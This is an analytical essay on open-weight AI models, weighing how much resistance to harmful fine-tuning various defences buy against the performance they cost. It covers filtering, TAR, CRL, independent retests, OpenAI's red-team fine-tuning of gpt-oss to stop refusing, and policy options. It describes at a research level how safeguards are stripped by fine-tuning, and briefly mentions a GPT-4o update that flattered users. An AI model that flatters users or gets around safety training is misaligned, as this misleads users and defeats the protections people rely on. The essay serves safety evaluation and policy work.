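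These models are all smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, so they extend the test to other subjects and data but not to a larger scale. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to its gpt-oss models, which are larger. They add that developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered, which makes such results hard to compare. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that very capable models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses.

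Besides filtering out medical documents, Glarou and Jaggi trained the model to do worse on them. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed documents. The table shows results for models with about one billion parameters. The first four columns of figures give the change in loss relative to an unfiltered twin, so lower is better except in the medical column. The last column gives the amount of medical text an attacker needed to match the twin at predicting research papers from PubMed, a medical database.

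| Method | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

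With suppression, the attack had to be 20 times longer than with filtering alone, and the model's biology performance suffered less than with token filtering or RMU. Still, the attack's two million tokens equal only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The results also come from only one pretraining run per model.

The attack on document filtering took 0.10 million tokens here and 85–92 million in the Wikipedia experiment, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million. Much of this gap probably comes from how each experiment defined a successful attack. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on educational web pages, so even the unfiltered model may have been poor at predicting research papers. An attacker could then match it largely by teaching the filtered model how such papers are written. In the Wikipedia experiment, the attacker had to match a model that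 had already been trained on much similar text, and *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of facts. A publisher should therefore not treat 0.10 million tokens as the amount needed to restore medical knowledge, or 305 million as a general measure of how long filtering lasts.

### What filtering can't leave out

Filtering is cheap only for a publisher who is about to pretrain a model anyway. One training run in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days on 128 H100 processors, and the compute contract for all the project's pretraining cost $476,000. SpecDef alters a finished model in seconds. Casper and colleagues point out that a publisher may discover only at the end of a long run that the filter didn't work, and then has to start again. SGTM partly avoids a second run, because one run produces both a full model and a version with the knowledge removed.

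Removing text also hurts performance more when data is scarce. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that using no filter can be best when a developer has more computation than fresh text to train on. The paper studies quality filters, but a safety filter that removes harmless documents also shrinks the limited supply of text.

Filtering by topic can't remove some harmful abilities, because the model learns them from the same data it needs for its intended task. Removing every photograph that could help a stalker guess countries would also remove the churches and lakeshores that the ImageNet classifier is supposed to recognise. Casper and colleagues raise the same concern about computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

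Filtering also seems to work poorly against general tendencies, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text. It resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, but was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for behaviour that needs no special knowledge.

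Even where filtering works, a user can supply the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each based on a research paper's abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The danger may be limited when a document plainly states the answer, since someone who has found the document could read it without the model.

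## Is the resistance gained worth the performance lost?

From the day of release, a protected model's lost performance affects everyone who uses it. The resistance helps only when someone tries to fine-tune the model for harm, and it weakens as that person's attack budget grows. So a publisher needs to know how many attackers the protection would stop.

Suppose that harmful fine-tuning takes effort b₀ on the unprotected model and b₁ on the protected one. Attackers with a budget below b₀ would have failed anyway, and those with more than b₁ still succeed. Only the people in between make a difference:

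harm prevented = attackers × share with budgets between b₀ and b₁ × harm per attacker

performance lost = users × loss per user

Raising the effort from ten minutes to an hour might stop almost nobody, but raising it to several months might stop nearly everyone. The first formula also assumes that attackers work alone. If one succeeds and republishes the altered model, the others can download it, and the harm prevented falls towards zero.

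### A curve for each attack budget

A publisher could compare defences by plotting retention against resistance, as follows:

1. State the attack budget, including the data, the number of training steps and the number of attempts.
2. Train several versions of each defence, from weak to strong.
3. Measure each version's retention before any attack.
4. Attack each version within the budget, and record the most harmful result that leaves the model usable.
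5. Plot one point per version, and add the unprotected model for comparison.

The attacker's budget matters as much as the trade-off curve between resistance and performance. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) compares this to the ratings for burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover longer attacks.

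One version of a model beats another if it is better on either resistance or performance and no worse on the other. A version that no other version beats is Pareto optimal. *Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (2024) applies this term to removing knowledge from language models.

Among the TAR variants that Tamirisa and colleagues tested, the version without the activation-matching term was easier to attack and kept less general ability than the two full versions, so a publisher would have no reason to choose it. The full version that was harder to attack kept less general ability than the other, so the choice between them depends on how much general ability the publisher is willing to give up. The resistance results are averages over many attacks, though, and a real attacker would keep the most successful one.

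Each budget needs its own curve, because a defence that works at one budget can fail at a larger one. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) plots general ability against unlearning for several methods, with separate points for different amounts of relearning. Two of the methods had deteriorated badly after 50 relearning steps, which a plot without relearning would not have shown.

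### What independent tests found

Outside researchers have mostly measured larger performance losses and weaker resistance than a defence's developers did. Qi's group retested the published RepNoise and TAR models, using only the kinds of attack that the developers had said their defences could withstand. The group includes Peter Henderson, who introduced self-destructing models, so it wasn't hostile to such defences.

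TAR's developers reported that two of three fine-tuning tests restored almost no biosecurity knowledge and that the third restored accuracy to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated each test five times, the results varied widely. The developers' figures fell within the range, but in every test the most accurate run exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy of the unprotected model. At two of the settings RepNoise's developers had used, the most harmful of five runs was also almost as harmful as the same attack on an unprotected model.

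The claims for TAR have also become more modest. Qi and colleagues cite a claim that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas the published abstract by Tamirisa and colleagues claims "hundreds of steps" and says that the method preserves benign capabilities. The second part is hard to square with the scores that Qi and colleagues measured before any attack:

| Test | What the model has to do | Unprotected | TAR |
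|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose an answer on an academic subject | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| BBH | Solve varied reasoning problems | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics | 20.4% | 4.2% |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |

The model could hardly solve a school mathematics problem, although its MMLU drop of 10.7 points, close to the developers' own average, suggests a model that is somewhat worse but still useful. Qi and colleagues found that it often produced nonsense, which lowers scores most on tests that require written-out answers. This fits a loss of fluency better than a loss of reasoning ability, but either way the model is of little use to someone who needs a worked solution.

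The protected model also got worse at ordinary biology. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 harmless questions, such as what microbiology is, and measured the fluency of its answers by their perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity rose from 3.8 to 16.4. It had risen to only 5.0 in an earlier release of TAR, whose retain set contained biology text by mistake. Taking that text out removed more of the model's hazardous knowledge, but also more of its ordinary biology knowledge.

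The model also answered more harmful requests unrelated to biological weapons. The share it answered rose from 22.2% to 32.2% on one set of requests and from 4.3% to 18.8% on another, probably because the protective training had weakened its ordinary refusals.

Other comparisons rank TAR low for the same reason. Dahlgren and Muhamed placed it last of eleven models on their combined measure of safety and capability, below an unprotected Llama. They report its total as both 0.145 and 0.161, but it comes last either way. Some newer methods show a similar pattern. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests whether models that have forgotten certain facts can be made to recover them. PALU, the method that best removed the facts, also resisted recovery, but it halved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on BBH. None of the methods removed the facts, resisted their recovery and preserved the model's ability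 all at once.

### How many extra steps?

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues measure the delay directly by putting other defences through the same relearning test as SpecDef. The table shows how many steps each model took to pass 60% accuracy at the five training settings, with a limit of 510 steps. Percentages in brackets are the final accuracies of models that didn't reach 60%.

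| Model | Accuracy at start | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Setting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | 40.8% | – | – | – | 510 (47.6%) | 126 |

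At setting 2, TAR roughly quadrupled the number of fine-tuning steps an attack needed, from about 30 to about 126. At setting 1, the attack did not succeed at any point in the test. But the attacker chooses the setting, so the fairest comparison is between the fastest attacks, which took 10 steps without protection and 66 with TAR.

The delays are less impressive than these ratios suggest. The long attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about six seconds per step on two data-centre processors. At that pace, the 96 extra steps at setting 2 would take about ten minutes. The trade-off for that delay is that the TAR model fails at school mathematics for every user.

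The strongly filtered model resisted fine-tuning for at least 126 steps and lost only 1.7 points on MMLU, so filtering looks better than TAR on both measures. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the filtered model is different from and weaker than the one used for TAR, and a weaker model may learn any biology more slowly.

Step counts also depend heavily on what the attacker trains on. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 steps on research papers, compared with the 126 steps on test questions here. Training on the questions may have partly taught the models how to take the test. The unprotected Llama started at only 48.2%, but Tamirisa and colleagues measured 70.5% for a closely related model, so it may already have known many of the answers. Rosati and colleagues were also comparing these defences with their own method, SpecDef, and the starting accuracies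 differ, so the table is better evidence that the delays are short than of the exact ranking.

### A nearly even exchange in image classifiers

For classifiers, the best evidence on resistance comes from Li and colleagues' retest of the condition-number method on ResNet18. They found that this and other protections weakened greatly when conditions differed from those the defender had assumed. Their baseline measures resistance when the attacker does what the defender expected.

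With Stanford Cars withheld, a newly trained output layer averaged 28.3% accuracy on the unprotected features and 22.7% on the protected ones, a loss of 5.6 points for the attacker. In the original experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the same protection lowered ResNet18's ImageNet accuracy by 5.9 points, so ordinary users lost about as many points as the attacker. The attacker's relative loss was larger, at about a fifth of the correct answers compared with about a twelfth for ordinary users.

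The two losses come from separate runs, so the match is only approximate. On a second set of car photographs, the attacker lost 3.9 points. These losses are averages over 50 passes through the data, and on flowers, another withheld task, the gap had disappeared by the last pass. A publisher seems to have little reason to accept such a trade for ResNet18. The vision transformer gained accuracy under the same method and had a much higher RIR, so it might offer a better trade, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

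### *TamperBench*

*TamperBench* is the broadest comparison of defences for language models. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with built-in defences, against nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning that accidentally weakens refusals. For each pair of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that stayed within the 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro score. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are.

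All 21 models reached a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74. The table compares two of the defences with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the unprotected model they started from.

| Model | MMLU-Pro before attack | Worst-case harmfulness after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | about 45% | 0.88 |
| CRL | about 45% | 0.87 |
| TAR | about 18% | 0.76 |

CRL, which builds on circuit breaking, lost no measurable performance but gained almost no resistance to the worst attack. TAR gained some resistance but lost more than half of its performance score. TAR's lower harmfulness may come partly from this general decline, since a model that answers badly also gives less convincing harmful answers.

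Different versions of *TamperBench* draw different conclusions about a defence called Triplet, which is probably the same method as CRL. The February 2026 abstract calls it "a leading alignment-stage defense", and the workshop abstract says it is often the most robust and capability-preserving one. The later conference version doesn't single it out in the abstract and concludes that current defences largely fail. These statements are compatible, since Triplet could be the best of several weak defences. But a publisher who read only the earlier abstracts could easily expect too much from Triplet.

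Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences to three models. Four defences, including CRL and Booster, left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both chat-tuned models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not change it on the other two.

The results improved in an experiment with a smaller attack, in which the attacker could take at most 64 steps and 2% of the training data was harmful. Harmfulness had been 0.56 on both Qwen3-8B and the base version of Llama-3-8B. After the researchers tuned Booster's settings for this attack, it dropped to 0.07 on the Qwen model but only to 0.41 on the Llama one. Tuning also reduced the loss of performance in five of six cases. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 8 points instead of 14. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was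 at least 0.82 for every version of the defences, tuned or not.

*TamperBench* tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests. It doesn't test filtering or other methods that leave a model without harmful knowledge, so its results provide little evidence about those methods.

### Does a delay still deter casual misuse?

Defenders of partial protection reply that it doesn't have to stop everyone. Qi and colleagues partly agree, noting that defences that fail in the worst case may still make attacks harder, and that a safeguard would be useful even if it only kept people from accidentally removing a model's refusals.

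The reply is most convincing when fine-tuning makes a model harmful by accident. After harmless fine-tuning in *TamperBench*, the model protected with CRL had an average harmfulness of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the unprotected model, with no measurable loss on MMLU-Pro. Someone who fine-tunes a model for customer service isn't searching for the configuration that does the most damage, so a modest obstacle can help. In these cases, even a small gain in resistance is worth having if users give up almost nothing for it.

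Resistance to fine-tuning is less effective against people who want a model without safeguards but have little skill, because they can use a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) counts about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people have explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Resistance therefore has to be judged against the time and resources of the most capable person who shares the result. If that person can get past an obstacle in ten minutes, it won't stop casual users for long.

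A safe that resists a burglar for fifteen minutes is useful because a guard may arrive in that time, but nobody interrupts an attacker who is fine-tuning downloaded weights on their own computer. The attacker can also try again as often as they like. A delay helps only if it is long enough to make them give up, or if society uses the time to prepare for the misuse.

Skill may become less of an obstacle too because, as the forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out, a bad actor may have an AI model to do the engineering. Tamper resistance then depends on how much the attack costs, and the essay calls the current barriers "frighteningly low". Casper estimated in November 2025 that current methods withstand a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred at best.

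An AI assistant can choose training settings and fix broken code, but it can't as easily supply computation or specialised data. Partial protection should therefore deter more people when it makes the attacker find something scarce. Filtering the training data does this. The attacker in *Deep Ignorance* needed a large collection of hazardous-biology papers and still hadn't restored what the filter removed. Having to find that much data would deter many people who would accept an extra ten minutes of work, and filtering had little effect on the model's general performance. A well-funded group could still gather more data and train for longer.

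## What does the trade-off mean for publishing a model's weights?

A company that hosts its own model can avoid much of the trade-off between performance and resistance, because it can screen requests without changing the weights and undo a bad change. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with its larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

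### Users can choose another model

If protection makes an open-weight model noticeably worse, people can download a rival. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on December 1 and compared it with other models on a dozen benchmarks (Amazon, 2026). On DeepSWE, a coding test, Ergo scored 74.2%, between two Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro (77.9%) and GLM 5.3 (69.5%). A loss of five points would have moved Ergo from second to third among the open-weight models. TAR's average loss on MMLU was about twice as large, although losses on one test don't translate directly into losses on another.

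Users can also keep using the publisher's earlier model. If version 1 is unprotected and version 2 is protected but worse, nobody can make them upgrade. Some users choose open weights for this reason. *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026) reports an argument by Guillaume Lample, chief scientist of the French company Mistral, that companies can build cybersecurity defences on an open-weight model without fearing that its developer will withdraw it.

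Amazon says its customers also want to run models on their own hardware or customise them with their own data. In a testimonial that Mistral published, the consulting firm Booz Allen praised the option of tailoring Mistral Large 4 to its missions. Other companies fine-tune models to make them safer, as Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes for NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Blocking all fine-tuning would prevent this customisation and safety work as well as harmful fine-tuning.

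### When protection is worth its cost

A publisher can write the decision as an inequality. Protection is worth adding if

users × loss per user < attackers × share stopped × share without an alternative × harm per attacker

The right-hand side is the harm prevented. It counts only the stopped attackers who can't get an equally capable unprotected model elsewhere, and the share of stopped attackers in that position can easily be close to zero. For example, many unprotected ImageNet classifiers are free to download, so protecting one more wouldn't stop a stalker from building a country guesser, but it would make that classifier slightly worse for its users.

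For an example with invented numbers, suppose that a language model has 200,000 users and that protection makes it worth $50 a year less to each of them. Every year 1,000 people try to fine-tune it for serious harm. Protection would stop 20% of them, but 90% of those could switch to another model that is just as good. Each of the others would do $400,000 of harm on average, which could mean one chance in 2,500 of a $1 billion disaster. Then

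performance lost = 200,000 × $50 = $10 million

harm avoided = 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × $400,000 = $8 million

With these numbers, the publisher should release the model unprotected. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Performance lost | Harm avoided | Protect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $8 million | No |
| 80% of stopped attackers have an alternative | $10 million | $16 million | Yes |
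| 99% of stopped attackers have an alternative | $10 million | $0.8 million | No |
| Protection stops 2% of attackers | $10 million | $0.8 million | No |
| Protection costs each user $5 | $1 million | $8 million | Yes |

The answer depends most on the share of attackers who have an alternative. When that share is around 90%, a change of a few percentage points greatly alters the number of attackers without one, and the decision flips at 87.5%. Total expected harm is also proportional to the average harm per attacker, which is probably the hardest input to estimate because it depends on rare disasters.

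Alternatives also limit what users lose. If protection makes a model worth $50 less to a user, but a free rival is worth only $5 less than the unprotected model, the user can switch and lose only $5. So when a close unprotected rival exists, protection does little to help or harm the public, and the publisher loses its users. Protection matters more for a model that is well ahead of other open-weight models, until one of them catches up.

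Publishers who apply the inequality separately can reach the wrong decision. Suppose three publishers have equally capable models, each with 200,000 users, and the same 1,000 attackers could use any of the three. Each publisher finds that every attacker has an alternative, so none adds protection. If all three added it, their users would lose $30 million in total, but the harm avoided would be 1,000 × 0.20 × $400,000 = $80 million. Joint protection would fail if an equally capable model without protection were already available, since nobody can recall it, or if a fourth publisher released one. It can therefore withhold only abilities that no unprotected open model has yet.

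### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI researchers estimated something close to the right-hand side of the inequality before releasing gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computation but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They carried out the attack themselves.

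They first trained the model to stop refusing, using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

To make the model as capable as possible in biology, the researchers trained it to use a web browser, answer questions from several biology datasets, and find mistakes that another model had inserted into laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

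Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model, but mostly by a small margin, and it scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. Fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. They concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

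They hadn't fine-tuned the rival models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do, which makes the conclusion stronger. But they also didn't train gpt-oss on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data, and they acknowledge that this might have improved it further. They warn against looking only at what each release adds, as the three publishers in the example do, because a series of small additions could eventually make open models dangerous.

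The filtering had little measurable effect on test scores. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss scored similarly on general and biology tests to o4-mini, a closed model whose training data hadn't had the same cut. Halving a dataset is much milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed every document its filter rejected. Also, o4-mini isn't an unfiltered version of gpt-oss, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect on general performance.

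### What other publishers report

Few other publishers had reported tests like these by late 2025. Casper and colleagues took the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released a general-purpose language model that year, and read the technical report or model card for each one's most popular model. The table lists six of the ten.

| Model | Publisher | Safety-related choice of training data | Protective training | Harmful fine-tuning tests |
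|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | One paragraph | No mention | Separate paper |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | One paragraph | No mention | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention | No mention |

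None of the ten documents mentions protective training, so none reports how much it reduces performance. Only OpenAI had reported fine-tuning its model to be harmful. Casper and colleagues caution that a publisher may use a technique without writing about it. Some of the entries on training data also describe later safety training instead of pretraining data filtering, even though filtering matters more for resistance.

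Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on its own servers on October 6, 2026, and planned to publish the weights on October 27. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities were to test the model between those dates. A staged release like this gives a publisher time to try harmful fine-tuning while it can still cancel the release of the weights.

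Mistral promotes the released model's safety by citing its 96.6% refusal rate on malicious cybersecurity requests. Mistral measured rates of 84% for Google's Gemma 4 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These rates matter to people who use the models unmodified, but they are weak evidence of resistance to harmful fine-tuning, since Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals by fine-tuning.

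Even strong protection for Mistral Large 4 might not have prevented much harm. The model scored 51% on a test of finding, reproducing and fixing software vulnerabilities, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57%. An attacker looking for vulnerabilities could use the DeepSeek model instead, unless it were protected too.

Outsiders often can't check whether a publisher filtered its data. The European Open Source AI Index's entry *Mistral Large 3* lists no information on the pretraining or fine-tuning data for Mistral's previous large model.

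### Rules on fine-tuned open models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, even if they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply, and its signatories include OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Mistral. Signatories commit to safety measures that are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they release the model. The code mentions data filtering and staged access as possible measures but doesn't prescribe a particular kind of protective training.

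The European Commission also issued guidelines that month on people who modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, they take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so the threshold for that model would be about 700,000 hours. The long attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 34 processor-hours on a much smaller model. Most harmful fine-tuning would therefore fall far below the threshold, leaving the original publisher as the main party with duties under these rules.

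In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights, based on the evidence then available. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published guidance, which has no legal force. Scale AI describes it as a list of risks to companies that deploy open-weight models, with tests for measuring those risks.

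### Should the law require protection?

The main argument for a requirement is that publishers have too little reason to protect models voluntarily. They lose users if performance falls, while other people suffer most of the harm from misuse. Casper and colleagues write that private companies currently have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models. A rule that covered every publisher would also stop the three publishers from each waiting for the others.

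Wallace and colleagues write that if progress continues, even small open models may reach the level that OpenAI classes as "High" risk. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They think safe releases will then probably need new approaches, such as methods that prevent users from tuning a model for certain tasks. Casper and colleagues add that effective safeguards could help prevent a backlash against open models.

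In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The duty would have covered copies that other people had fine-tuned, up to a limit on the computation used for fine-tuning. Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who considered the bill the minimum regulation needed. Opponents included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who argued that it would discourage open releases and damage academic research. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

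Researchers are particularly interested in models they can alter. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. They also warn that keeping some models closed could hinder open science or concentrate power. If a law required strong protection for release, publishers who couldn't achieve it would have to keep their models closed. Protection that blocked all fine-tuning would also hamper research on the models that were released.

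Small developers would also find it harder to comply. Many start from another company's weights and can't filter the original training data. Those that pretrain their own model may have to repeat the run if a filter fails. A run the size of gpt-oss-120b's takes about 140 times as much processor time as one of the main runs in *Deep Ignorance*. Even testing can be expensive, since Wallace and colleagues modelled an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget.

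A requirement would also be hard to enforce. A developer could in principle use cryptography to prove how it trained a model, but Casper and colleagues report that this takes far too much computation for models with billions of parameters. So regulators would have to rely on fine-tuning tests, and Casper and colleagues worry that weak tests could encourage developers to add superficial safeguards just to pass them.

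These objections are strongest against a law that makes every open-weight publisher use protective training, because users would lose performance for resistance that an attacker can often overcome within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. They are weaker against requiring publishers of the most capable models to attempt harmful fine-tuning before release and report the results. Testing doesn't change the released weights, so it doesn't make the model worse for users. A threshold based on capability could exempt most small developers, and the published results would help other publishers estimate how many attackers already have another model they could use.
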